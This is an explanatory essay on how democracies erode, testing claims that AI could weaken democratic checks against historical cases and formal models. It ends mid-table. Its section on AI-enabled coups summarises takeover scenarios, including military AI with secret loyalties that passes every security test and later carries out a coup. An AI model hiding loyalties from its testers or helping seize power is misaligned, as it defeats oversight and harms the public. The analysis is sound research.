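# Gradual and Sudden Democratic Breakdown as Evidence about AI and Institutional Erosion

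## How democracies decline, and what a threshold would mean

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of democratic institutions by the people who hold state power. It can end in dictatorship or leave a democracy that works less well than before. Political scientists have more than a century of cases to study, including armies that overthrew governments, elected presidents who shut their parliaments, and more recently leaders who took control of courts, broadcasters and election commissions one law at a time. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence argue that AI could wear down democratic checks in small steps, with little visible harm, until a shock makes those checks fail. The historical cases can show whether democracies have failed that way before, but only if we distinguish between some terms that people often use loosely.

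### The forms of backsliding

Much subsequent work starts from the typology in political scientist Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). She defined backsliding as any state-led weakening or removal of the institutions that sustain an existing democracy. Because this definition is broad, she divided backsliding into six forms and asked how common each had become since the Cold War.

| Form | What happens | Trend in Bermeo's account |
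|---|---|---|
| Classic coup | Soldiers or other state elites illegally oust the executive and set no date for giving power back | Falling; the chance that a democracy faces any kind of coup hit a thirty-year low after 1995 |
| Self-coup | An elected leader suspends the constitution and seizes extra power in one sweep | Falling; five in the 1990s, then only one (Niger) from 2000 to 2013 |
| Election-day fraud | Officials stuff ballot boxes or falsify the count | Falling, by near-consensus among observers |
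| Promissory coup | Plotters oust an elected government in the name of democracy and promise new elections | Rising as a share of successful coups, from 35 percent before 1990 to 85 percent after |
| Executive aggrandizement | An elected leader removes checks on the executive step by step, mostly by legal means | Rising, on the evidence of cases rather than a count |
| Strategic manipulation of elections | The government tilts the contest long before polling day, through media access, registration rules, public money or a packed election commission | Rising; monitors reported more harassment of oppositions and more disqualified candidates |

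Her coup data end in 2014, so the trends describe roughly the quarter-century after the Cold War. Promissory coups also make up a growing share of a shrinking total, which does not necessarily mean they became more frequent. Their leaders' promises to restore democracy were unreliable. Of the twelve promissory coups that succeeded in democracies between 1990 and 2012, the one in Honduras led to a vote within five months, but voters in Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji waited more than six years. Only Lesotho later recorded a substantial gain in rights.

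Ecuador under Rafael Correa shows how aggrandizement works. In 2007 Correa asked voters whether to elect an assembly to write a new constitution, and 82 percent said yes. The assembly then sent Congress into permanent recess and took over its legislative work. Voters approved the constitution in 2008. New rules followed on party licences, district boundaries and the allocation of seats, and new laws made journalists liable for information the authorities judged untrue or out of context. By 2013 Correa's party held 73 percent of the seats in the legislature. Each step had a vote or a lawful decree behind it. Bermeo sees this as the defining feature of aggrandizement, because it lets the leader present every change as the will of the people.

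She explains the shift toward such methods as a rational response to incentives. Donors began to cut aid after illegal seizures of power, which made coups costly. Election monitors made crude fraud riskier, although scholars disagree about how much of the decline in such fraud is due to monitoring.

### What the checks do, and why elections usually survive

A check is an institution that can stop or remove an executive. Elections remove leaders. Legislatures can reject laws, withhold money, investigate ministers and, in many countries, dismiss the head of government. Courts annul unlawful acts. The press and independent associations find out what the government is doing and tell voters. A professional civil service hands out jobs and benefits according to rules. Brookings's *Democratic erosion* argues that without one, an incumbent can use both to stay in office. Security forces matter most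 when a president has lost in court or at the polls, because he then needs armed support to stay in power.

Researchers sort these checks by whom the executive must answer to. Accountability to the legislature, the courts and other state bodies is horizontal, accountability to the media and civil society is diagonal, and accountability to voters is vertical. In *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022) followed 31 indicators of accountability through 69 autocratization episodes, which are continuous periods of substantial decline in a country's democracy score. Horizontal checks tended to weaken first, then diagonal ones, and electoral ones last, although the researchers had expected the media and civil society to suffer first. Since the mid-1990s, electoral checks have tended to weaken earlier in the sequence than they did before. In *How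 Autocratization Unfolds*, a revised study of 63 episodes, Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2025) found the same general order. It was similar whether democracy survived or broke down, which makes it a poor guide to how an episode will end, though this comparison is limited by how few democracies survived (only seven in the 2022 sample).

An aggrandizing leader has good reasons to leave elections in place. His claim to rule rests on having won one, and cancelling the next would invite sanctions and give his opponents something obvious to rally against. At first he may not need to cheat, since aggrandizement tends to happen where a majority already supports it. *Unwelcome Change* (Waldner and Lust, 2018) describes backsliding as making elections less competitive without entirely undermining them. In extreme cases, according to Freeman's *Sidestepping the Constitution*, incumbents protect themselves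 from being voted out.

For that reason, Laebens (2023), in *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, includes elections in her definition: an elected leader is aggrandizing when he weakens both horizontal and electoral accountability, more or less together, without suspending democratic institutions. A government that changes only one may be experimenting within democratic bounds, but one that weakens both is probably trying to escape control. The condition that institutions are not suspended separates aggrandizement from a self-coup. Rich, long-established democracies have also been given the label. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees clear signs of aggrandizement in the United States under Donald Trump's second presidency.

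### Five patterns of decline

A democracy that "eroded and then collapsed" could have gone through any of at least five kinds of process. They are easier to tell apart with an invented country as an example.

Corvia has 100 posts that help hold its president to account: judges, prosecutors, auditors, election commissioners and heads of public broadcasters. At the start, independent people hold all of these posts, and institutions block or reverse 90% of the government's unlawful acts. The president tries to lower this blocking rate by giving posts to loyalists.

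Suppose he fills five posts a year and the blocking rate drops by four percentage points each year, from 90% to 86% to 82%. In this kind of steady decline, each step has the same effect however far the erosion has already gone, and no single year stands out.

Now suppose nothing happens for nine years. In the tenth, after a bombing in the capital, the president fills 50 posts by decree and the rate falls from 90 to 50. Then calm returns. A historian would find many years of almost no change and a few of very large change, each accompanied by a large act or a shock. Yet Corvia's institutions are no more fragile than they were under steady decline. Filling five posts still lowers the rate by four points, and the rate fell suddenly because the president filled all 50 at once.

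A threshold is a level of erosion at which a small further step has a much larger effect than earlier steps of the same size. The president again gives loyalists five posts a year, but this time one check can make up for the failure of another. Where a judge gives way, an auditor or a reporter still exposes the abuse, so the rate falls by only one point a year and stands at 80 when loyalists hold 50 posts. The next five posts give them a majority, and the rate drops to 45. That drop is 35 times as large as the year before, though the president filled the same number of posts. A researcher looking for a threshold needs to find a disproportionate effect like this, preferably at a similar level of erosion in several countries.

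Suppose the president then stops making appointments. If Corvia has crossed only a threshold, the rate stays at 45. If it has crossed a tipping point, the rate keeps falling, to 30 and then to 15, because each loss now causes another. Prosecutors who no longer expect the courts to protect them drop their cases. Editors then have less to print, and voters who hear of fewer abuses re-elect the president. The evidence for a tipping point is decline that continues after its original cause has stopped, together with a feedback that someone can trace.

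The last pattern appears only during recovery, when the opposition wins and begins to return posts to independent officials. During the decline, Corvia blocked 80 of every 100 unlawful acts when loyalists held 50 posts. During the recovery, it blocks only 15 when loyalists again hold 50, and it reaches 80 only once they hold fewer than 20. This is hysteresis, which means that reversing a change takes better conditions than those under which it happened. The same conditions therefore produce different outcomes depending on whether the country is declining or recovering. A point of no return is the extreme case, in which no feasible improvement restores the old rate. Recovery can also be slow because the original cause of the decline is still in place, as when loyalist judges have long terms that no new government can lawfully cut short. A slow recovery in that case does not demonstrate hysteresis.

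Corvia is easy to diagnose because we know both its push and its outcome, whereas real records mostly contain outcomes. Laebens acknowledges a version of this problem in her own method. It relies on expert ratings of institutions, so it tends to miss leaders who tried to concentrate power and failed. She used other studies to add three such leaders, from Colombia, the Dominican Republic and Czechia. Failed attempts are essential evidence for finding thresholds because they show how much pushing a democracy can withstand. Tipping points are even harder to observe, because leaders who are succeeding seldom stop pushing.

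### Real thresholds, legal ones and lines in a dataset

Laebens's "hegemonic phase" is the closest thing in this literature to a real threshold. She suggests that a leader normally needs at least two terms to build enough influence over the state and civil society for courts, legislatures and elections to stop constraining him. After that, removal by ordinary means becomes unlikely. In her 26 cases of aggrandizement between 1989 and 2019, eleven leaders left through electoral defeat or term limits, and none of them had reached the hegemonic phase. Part of this pattern follows from the definition, since a leader voted out after one term never gets the chance to become hegemonic. Leaders who reach the phase can still leave office. Nikola Gruevski of North Macedonia resigned under pressure from protests and international negotiation, Evo Morales of Bolivia fell to a military-backed upheaval,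 and Correa stepped down.

A legal threshold, by contrast, fixes the point at which a government gains a power on paper. Whether the country's politics change sharply at that point is an empirical question. In Ecuador under the 2008 constitution, as under Hungary's better-known rule, a two-thirds majority of the legislature can amend the constitution. Correa's party had more than that when the legislature voted in December 2015 to abolish presidential term limits. But Ecuador's largest changes, the new constitution and the removal of the old Congress, had come years earlier by another route. And even as the legislature prepared to lift the limits, Correa announced that he would not stand in 2017, after mass protests and defeats in local elections.

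Other thresholds exist only in the data. If a researcher counts Corvia as a democracy only while it blocks at least 50 unlawful acts in 100, a steady decline will make it "break down" in a single year, even though it declined no more that year than the year before. Such choices affect how much backsliding researchers find. Waldner and Lust report that one dataset registers backsliding in under 3 percent of its cases and another in over 11 percent.

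### Speed and reversibility

How quickly a democracy declines does not determine whether it can recover. Haiti's coup of 1991 was sudden, and an international intervention reversed it in 1994. Gambia's coup of 1994 was also sudden, but the officer who led it was still winning elections in 2001, and when Bermeo wrote, the country had not regained its earlier freedom. Among the slow cases, Ecuador recovered soon after Correa left and his chosen successor turned against him. Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez's aggrandizement was also gradual, did not recover, and Laebens classes it as a completed takeover.

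The same form of backsliding can happen at different speeds. The research organisation NORC treats El Salvador under Nayib Bukele between 2019 and 2022 as a case of swift backsliding, although Bukele worked with high approval ratings and legislative majorities, as did leaders elsewhere who moved more slowly.

Bermeo nevertheless thought in 2016 that the newer mix of forms was easier to reverse than the old one. She reasoned that piecemeal change leaves some institutions standing, and these can correct the others. Voters can take power back as long as some electoral competition remains, and people can organise if civil society still has some room. She also found that the dictatorships that follow failed democracies had become shorter-lived and less harsh.

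Her own account includes the main counterargument. Changes to electoral districts or registration rules are too arcane to bring crowds into the street, and a government can dismiss protesting judges and journalists as special interests. Gradual decline therefore leaves opponents with the means to resist but no occasion to use them. In late 2015 she saw hope in Correa's decision not to run again and in the Venezuelan opposition's new legislative supermajority, but neither is still a reason for hope.

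What each leader dismantled first may explain why one country recovered and the other did not. Bermeo (2022), in *Questioning Backsliding*, suspects that party competition offers little protection once an aspiring autocrat has written biased electoral laws or restricted civic groups before he next faces the voters. The statistics do not yet show even how often democracies survive backsliding, since the two estimates she compares are 23 percent and 71 percent.

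## The claim that AI could weaken democratic checks until they fail

Writers who think AI could cause a catastrophe have mostly imagined a sudden event. The usual example is a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) that pursues a badly chosen goal and seizes whatever it needs. A newer argument is that AI could gradually weaken institutions until they fail. Its main proponents were writing about the future of humanity, with democracy as one part of it, and they disagree about whether the decline would end in a sudden collapse.

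### Erosion followed by a trigger

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about existential catastrophe, by which she means human extinction or a decline from which humanity's potential never recovers. Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger comes from abrupt, large-scale events such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions build up, "gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

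In this hypothesis, resilience is roughly a society's capacity to correct itself. A disruption starts in one place, such as the labour market, and spreads to politics or the military, where other disruptions amplify it. As the damage builds, the society becomes less able to correct itself, so the next disruption is more likely to make things worse than to prompt a repair. Partial recoveries can still happen. Past some critical level, even a modest disturbance can set off failures that spread through the whole system. The hypothesis therefore combines a threshold, a tipping point and a point of no return, and each needs its own evidence.

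She describes the political process as a feedback loop between governments and citizens. A government uses AI to watch people more closely, people resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions further. She notes that elected governments have already used spyware at home, against opposition politicians in Greece and civil society groups in Poland.

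Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made reasoned public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance is so widespread that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents at once. Financial markets collapse and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Governments are too absorbed in their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

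This scenario does not show how much the earlier erosion contributed. Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile system, but a simultaneous blackout on three continents would severely damage a healthy one too. Such a blackout resembles the year in which Corvia's president filled 50 posts at once, when a very large shock had a very large effect. To isolate the role of erosion, we would have to compare how weakened and intact societies respond to similar shocks. Some comparisons of this kind are possible, because democracies with strong checks and those with weak ones have both experienced disputed elections, economic crises and attempted coups.

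She does not say where the critical thresholds lie, but suggests researchers could locate them through risk assessment, historical precedent, expert judgement and continuous monitoring. She also calls for models researchers can check against historical data.

### Loss of leverage without a trigger

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a decline that can occur without a final shock, a hostile AI or a leader who sets out to dismantle anything. They apply the argument to the economy, culture and the state, and begin the part about the state by asking why governments serve their citizens at all.

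Governments have reason to protect their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to run the economy and the administration, pay taxes, and defend the state. Even a dictator needs security forces, whose members can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow him. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed states to become more inclusive, because a state competing with its neighbours required an educated workforce and a motivated army. They suspect that this dependence may protect citizens more than elections do, though its effect is hard to see because no state has ever existed without it.

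AI could then reduce each form of dependence. If AI systems produce most of a country's output, the government can live on taxes from AI profits and has less reason to care whether its population is educated and productive. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons can do the work of police and soldiers. AI can also draft laws, decide cases and administer programmes. Governments have strong incentives to adopt AI for this work, since rival states will and software is cheaper than staff. If a government can control the software, using it also reduces the risk of officials or soldiers building their own power base or objecting on grounds of conscience.

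AI could weaken democratic checks until citizens keep their formal rights but have no way to enforce them. In this scenario, people still vote and oversight boards still meet, but politicians rely on AI to recommend laws and even to explain existing ones, and the law becomes too complex for citizens to follow. A government that can predict and stop unrest has little to fear from protest and loses less by restricting civil liberties. People may see little reason to object if crime falls and public services improve. Early wage gains could also be misleading. In one simplified model, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before it is complete.

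The step from losing leverage to losing rights is the least certain. Retired people supply little labour and no military service, yet in many democracies they keep the vote and receive generous pensions. This suggests that rights can outlast a person's usefulness to the state. But the institutions that protect retired people still depend on other people's work, so we cannot infer from this case what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone. The nearest existing cases are "rentier" states, which live on oil revenue or other outside income and depend less on taxing their citizens.

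Nancy Bermeo's definition of backsliding covers only what people in power do to institutions. The process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* could happen without anyone intending to weaken institutions, as officials and companies each make sensible-looking decisions to automate. It could also help a leader who wants more power, since fewer people would be able to refuse him. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, but they leave the question of where any tipping point lies to further research.

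### A sudden seizure of power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, also start from the fact that rulers need people, but they expect a sudden breakdown. A coup has always required many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. If AI can do their jobs, a very small group or even one person could seize power, including in an established democracy.

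They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state or a general could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few insiders could get exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they could take over.

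A plot becomes easier to keep secret as automation replaces the people it needs, and the last replacements have far larger effects than the first. Suppose a coup in Corvia takes 500 people, each with an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 percent. If automation reduces the number to 400, the chance rises only to 1.8 percent. Going from 200 people to 100 raises it from 13 to 37 percent, and replacing the last 100 makes secrecy certain. Real soldiers influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but the example shows how gradual automation could prepare a sudden seizure of power while every court and election still worked normally.

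The coup argument therefore conflicts with the accumulative hypothesis only in that it does not require courts, parliaments or the press to weaken first. Sudden seizure would be the greater worry if strong democracies have often fallen without prior erosion, but the accumulative account looks more plausible if breakdowns have usually followed years of decline.

### Objections and replies

AI may spread through society too slowly to have these effects. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories became little more productive with electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined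 about 50 kinds of decision in which institutions predict how a person will behave, such as criminal risk assessment, and found that most still use decades-old statistical methods. They think that as AI takes over more tasks, people will increasingly work on specifying and supervising what it does. If so, governments will still need workers and taxpayers, and the second step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument will fail or take a very long time.

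The essay cites an estimate that generative AI accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of US work hours in August 2024, which is a weak guide to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, although the coup argument and the part of *Gradual Disempowerment* about security forces both depend on it. The forum essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually without AI resembling earlier technologies.

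Slow adoption would give institutions time to adapt, but they would still have to notice the problem and act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why institutions might fail to do so. When a self-driving car crashes, everyone can see what failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. The harms of social media are harder to trace to a cause, researchers still dispute them, and regulators have been slow to act. Damage to democratic checks seems closer to the harms of social media. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred remedy is resilience, meaning that societies prepare now to cope with unexpected developments. Yet the Institute's follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

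They accept more of the accumulative hypothesis than their title suggests. They count democratic backsliding, mass surveillance, concentration of power and the decline of the free press as serious risks, which arise as people use AI for their own ends and so amplify existing instabilities. They note that Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on attackers such as hackers, whereas they worry about the ordinary course of capitalism. But they judge such risks "unlikely to be existential", so they disagree with her mainly about how bad the outcome would be and whether societies could recover, and much less about whether erosion will happen.

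Another historical objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 turned from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread fast, but most economies and supply chains recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small, interacting harms. She answers that the complexity is real, so governments should monitor for warning signs, but they cannot do this well without some idea of where the thresholds are.

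A healthy part of society could also rescue an unhealthy one, as when voters use the state to restrain companies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good, and cite the tobacco industry's decades of success in shaping both policy and public attitudes. They add that a rescue may only move the problem. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, it gains economic power over the citizens who are supposed to control it. But influence between institutions can also repair harm. Many governments eventually restricted tobacco, though long after the harm was known. The argument shows that rescue can fail or come late, but not that it usually does.

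### Four premises that history can test

The claim that AI could weaken democratic checks until they fail for good includes four premises about how democratic institutions decline and fail. We can test these premises against the history of democracies, but we can't use that history to determine whether AI will replace most human labour.

| Premise | What would support it | What would count against it |
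|---|---|---|
| Erosion can go unnoticed | Voters and courts tolerate early steps until resistance has become difficult | Opponents usually recognise early steps and reverse or punish them |
| Damage accumulates | Each loss makes later losses easier or leaves fewer institutions to respond | Institutions usually repair themselves between setbacks |
| There is a threshold | Beyond a similar level of erosion, small further steps or shocks do much greater harm | The harm stays in proportion to the push at every level of erosion |
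| Recovery afterwards is unlikely | Countries that break down rarely regain strong checks, even under good conditions | Many countries regain them within a few years |

"Unnoticed" needs a loose reading, because Ecuadorians could see every step Rafael Correa took. It matters more whether people understand the combined effect of the steps, and whether enough of them act while they still can.

Any of the premises could also be false on its own. Damage might accumulate without any threshold, as in Corvia's steady decline, or a country might cross a threshold and easily cross back, in which case the result would be a severe crisis rather than a permanent loss. The coup argument doesn't require that damage to courts and elections accumulate or that their decline have a threshold, but it does require that the plotters prepare unnoticed and then stay in power.

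Historical evidence cannot show that a democratic breakdown is "unrecoverable", to use Kasirzadeh's word, because a country that has not yet recovered may still do so. A century of cases can show how often democracies have recovered and how long it took them.

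## What formal theory says about small steps and sudden failure

Political scientists and economists have built mathematical models of how leaders, their rivals and the public respond to one another when a leader tries to escape control. Researchers can use these models to work out what would have to be true for small steps to end in sudden failure, and so what to look for in the historical record, but the models cannot show that real democracies have thresholds. Most of the models describe an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no one can do better by changing only their own choice.

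### Why citizens must agree on what counts as a violation

A ruler who commands the army can ignore a constitution unless enough people would act against him together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In his game, a ruler may violate the rights of either of two groups. Each group loses something by challenging him, and a challenge works only if both groups join it, so he can safely attack one group if the other stands aside. Each group helps the other only because it expects to get no help next time if it refuses.

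*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) extends this game to a large population. Each year the ruler divides a sum of money between himself and the citizens. The citizens can then protest at some cost to themselves, and the ruler loses office if enough of them do. Suppose there are 100 citizens and 100 units of money, and everyone values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's. The citizens can get at most 90 units a year, or 0.9 each, because a ruler who keeps 10 a year indefinitely does as well as one who takes all 100 once and is out of office the next year. A citizen who expects to receive nothing ever again unless the protest happens would give up as much as 8.1 units to take part, nine times his yearly share.

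The same model has another equilibrium, in which the ruler takes all 100 units every year and nobody protests because each person expects everyone else to stay at home. One unpunished violation, however small, moves the country from the good outcome to this one, and in the strategies Fearon describes it never moves back. The model therefore contains both a threshold and a point of no return, but only because the players hold those expectations. They are willing to protest because they fear a permanent loss.

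Coordination becomes harder when citizens know only how the ruler has treated them. Fearon shows that if they also cannot see one another's small protests, no peaceful equilibrium gives citizens anything. Elections help because everyone can see whether one took place and can learn from the count how many others are dissatisfied. In the published version, Fearon (2011) argues that when there is an electoral calendar with known rules, a ruler who suspends an election or blatantly rigs it gives people a shared signal to rebel.

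A careful ruler will avoid sending that signal. Suppose people in Corvia, the invented country with 100 posts that hold its president to account, will protest only if they expect at least 60 percent of the population to see his act as a violation. If he cancels an election, 95 percent see a violation, and everyone knows it. If he shortens the election commissioners' terms, only 40 percent do, and the rest see an administrative reform. Ten such reforms might protect him as well as cancelling the election would have, but none of them would lead people to expect the 60 percent needed for a protest.

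Fearon calls this a common path from democracy to dictatorship. A ruler has one opponent charged with a crime, buys a broadcaster, packs the election commission and pads the vote in a few places, but never so much that it becomes obvious he would have lost a fair contest. Fearon's example in 2006 was Russia under Vladimir Putin. Election monitors can help by giving everyone the same information at once, as they did before the protests in Ukraine in the winter of 2004–05, but groups of monitors can contradict one another.

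Fearon makes this argument informally, in his conclusion. In his formal model a ruler either holds an election or doesn't, so the model does not show how ambiguous a step must be to prevent coordination. Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, come closer to addressing this by varying how informative an election is. When citizens learn a lot about one another's preferences from the result, they can coordinate even after a close vote, which gives a losing leader a reason to leave office. But less informative elections can also lead an incumbent to step down.

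History suggests that a lost consensus can return. Fearon notes that the share of countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost half between 1989 and 1992. Of the 31 transitions in those years, 18 took place outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. He suspects that people saw crowds coordinate abroad and did the same at home, but he does not claim that his models explain this.

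### Cascades among people who watch one another

People often join a protest one after another, each waiting to see how many others have gone first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins. This differs from a threshold of erosion, which applies to a whole country.

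In a group of 100 people whose personal thresholds run from 0 to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 protests alone. That brings out the person with a threshold of 1, the two of them bring out the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are in the street. If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first protester still goes out, but nobody is willing to join a crowd of one, and the revolt ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. If the person with a threshold of 60 had moved to 61 instead, the average would be the same, but 60 people would have protested. The size of the revolt depends on where the first gap in the thresholds falls, which can't be worked out from the average.

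The same jump can happen without such a tidy chain, which no real country has. Granovetter also considered a bell-shaped spread of thresholds in which the average person joins once 25 percent of the population is protesting. If the standard deviation, a measure of how much thresholds vary, is 12 points, the protest stops at about 4 percent of the population. If it is 12.3, nearly everyone ends up protesting. The slightly wider spread adds just enough people willing to join early to keep the protest growing past the point where it would otherwise have stalled.

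The economist Timur Kuran used a similar model in *Now Out of Never* (1991) to explain the East European revolutions of 1989. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so neither the government nor its opponents can tell how close a revolt is. This explains why the revolutions came as a surprise, but it also makes the theory hard to test. If nobody can observe personal thresholds in advance, researchers have to infer them from the outcome, and almost any outcome will then fit the theory.

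Granovetter and Kuran wrote about crowds that begin to resist, but the same arithmetic applies when officials stop resisting and checks fail. Suppose each of Corvia's 100 post-holders gives way once a certain number of colleagues have done so, and those numbers run from 0 to 99. An auditor whose number is 0 gives way first, the others follow one by one, and every check in the country fails. If the official whose number is 1 had a number of 2 instead, only the auditor would give way. A researcher comparing these two versions of Corvia beforehand would see no difference between them.

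A cascade of this kind is a tipping point because it continues without further pressure. But it can also reverse. Officials who gave way because their colleagues did may start resisting again once others do, unless the government has replaced them by then.

### Why voters may keep a leader who weakens democracy

Other models address why voters don't remove such a leader while they can. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) puts ten models of backsliding into a common notation. Its four authors also helped build the three models of voters described here, so the review is a reliable guide to how those models work but not an independent judgement of them.

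Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, ask how people can fail to react in time to steps that will harm them. In their model, the incumbent begins with no unfair advantage, but each time he tilts elections in his favor, he becomes more likely to stay in office after voters have rejected him. Voters value democracy only for the chance to replace him later with someone better, and they weigh that chance against what they would lose now if the current challenger is worse.

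In Luo and Przeworski's model, democracy can fail in two ways. If voters find the incumbent very attractive, they knowingly let him entrench himself because they don't expect to want anyone else. If they would vote against him whoever the challenger was, he can stay in office only by cheating and has nothing to gain from restraint. An earlier version of the paper called these routes "populism" and "polarization". Democracy survives between these extremes, but voters must let a fairly popular incumbent make his hold on office somewhat more secure in exchange for his restraint.

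Late increases in the incumbent's advantage do much more damage than early ones of the same size. If his chance of surviving each election he loses rises from zero to 10 percent, the average number of elections voters need to remove him rises from one to 1.1. If his chance rises from 85 to 95 percent, the number rises from about 7 to 20, which is an increase from about 27 years to 80 with a vote every four years. The wait lengthens smoothly as his advantage grows, so no particular level of advantage marks the failure of democracy.

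As Grillo and colleagues present the model, this advantage can grow but never shrink, so an incumbent can become almost fully insulated from elections. This point of no return depends on the assumption that only voters can check the incumbent. The model has no court to annul an unfair electoral law and no allies who might abandon the incumbent.

Voters who dislike attacks on democracy can also end up rewarding them. Grillo and Prato, in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, assume that people judge a leader partly by what they expected of him. In their model, the leader first decides whether to challenge a democratic norm. If he does, citizens lower their expectations, and he then decides how far to go.

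Suppose a typical voter rates an ordinary government at 0, a challenge to democracy followed by a partial retreat at −2, and full escalation at −10. After a challenge, she thinks retreat and escalation are equally likely, so she expects −6. If the leader retreats, the outcome is −2, which is 4 better than she expected. If she weighs relief as heavily as the outcome itself, she rates him at −2 + 4 = +2. That is higher than the 0 she would have given him for leaving democracy alone, even though he has done some harm. If he escalates fully, he gets −10 and a further −4 for disappointment, so voters still punish him for it.

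Grillo and Prato's main example is Matteo Salvini, who was deputy prime minister of Italy until 2019. He defied the president over the choice of a finance minister, threatened to remove a critical journalist's police protection and opened investigations against judges who had ruled against him. The rulings stood, the journalist kept his protection and a less controversial figure became finance minister. Support for Salvini's party in the polls nearly doubled in little over a year. But the polls can't separate relief at these outcomes from other reasons for supporting the party, such as agreement with him on immigration.

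Voters feel relief only if they were unsure what the leader wanted. If they already knew the leader was a moderate, moderate behavior would not relieve them. The basic model also covers only one challenge, and that challenge does not change the leader's chance of surviving an election defeat. The model can explain why a small attack benefits the leader, but it does not include the cumulative effect of repeated attacks or a point of no return.

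Uncertainty about the leader does a different kind of harm in a model by Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2021). A new leader proposes a reform that gives him more power. He may be an ideologue who wants only to change policy, or a closet autocrat who wants power for its own sake, and voters cannot tell which. In the version set out by Grillo and colleagues, voters want a policy change of size β and believe there is a probability α that he is a closet autocrat. If both types propose the same reform, its size ρ tells voters nothing new. They do better keeping the leader than returning to the old policy as long as

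ρ ≤ 2β / (1 + α).

If voters want a change of 0.3 and put the chance of an autocrat at 10 percent, they accept reforms up to about 0.55. If they put it at 50 percent, they accept only 0.4. An autocrat therefore has a strong incentive to propose the largest reform voters will accept, just as a sincere reformer would, and voters may learn their mistake only after he has the power. Grillo and colleagues infer that established democracies may be more exposed to this danger, other things equal, because their citizens hardly suspect it could happen to them.

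The limit in this formula is how large a reform voters will tolerate. Democracy does not suddenly become more fragile when a reform exceeds that limit. A larger reform makes further power grabs easier, but the model ends with the voters' regret and does not cover whether they can still remove the incumbent.

### Ratchets and broken truces

Legislatures and rival parties can also let a leader reach a point of no return. In a model by Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2023), which Grillo and colleagues summarise, a legislature decides whether to let the executive expand its own authority. The legislature disagrees with the executive in normal times but would want a strong response in an emergency, and it doesn't know which is coming. It may therefore agree to a modest expansion.

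That agreement changes the next negotiation. Suppose the legislature allows detention without charge for seven days, and the government later asks for thirty. If the legislature refuses, the government still keeps the seven days. Each concession becomes the starting point for the next request, so the government's authority grows one accepted step at a time. This effect depends on concessions being permanent, because a law that expired after a year would return both sides to the original rule.

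Helmke, Kroeger and Paine (2022) model a truce between two parties that alternate in power. Either could tilt elections while in office, for instance by redrawing districts. Both hold back because after a single breach, both would tilt elections whenever they could, forever. The truce survives only if both parties have little ability to tilt elections and their abilities are about equal. If one party slowly becomes better at it, the truce may hold for years, then collapse at once when a small further gain makes tilting elections worthwhile.

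This comes close to the claim that small changes in conditions can set up a sudden failure, and both steps have a clear cause. But the collapse is permanent because of the punishment assumed in the model. Parties that could agree to a new truce would eventually recover.

### An equation with hysteresis

Hysteresis, in which a change takes better conditions to undo than those under which it happened, is easiest to see in a single equation:

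dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the strength of a country's checks, positive when they are strong and negative when they are weak, and r is the support for them from outside, such as public backing or a healthy economy. The left side is the speed at which checks strengthen or weaken. The term x represents feedback, in which strong checks protect one another and grow stronger while weak ones undermine one another. The term −x³ stops either process from running on forever. The equation is an illustration that nobody has fitted to a democracy, and its numbers have no real-world units.

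Suppose support falls slowly from 0.4 to −0.4 and then rises again, with enough time at each level for the checks to settle.

| Support (r) | Strength of checks as support falls | Strength of checks as support recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.20 | 1.09 | −0.88 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | −1.09 |
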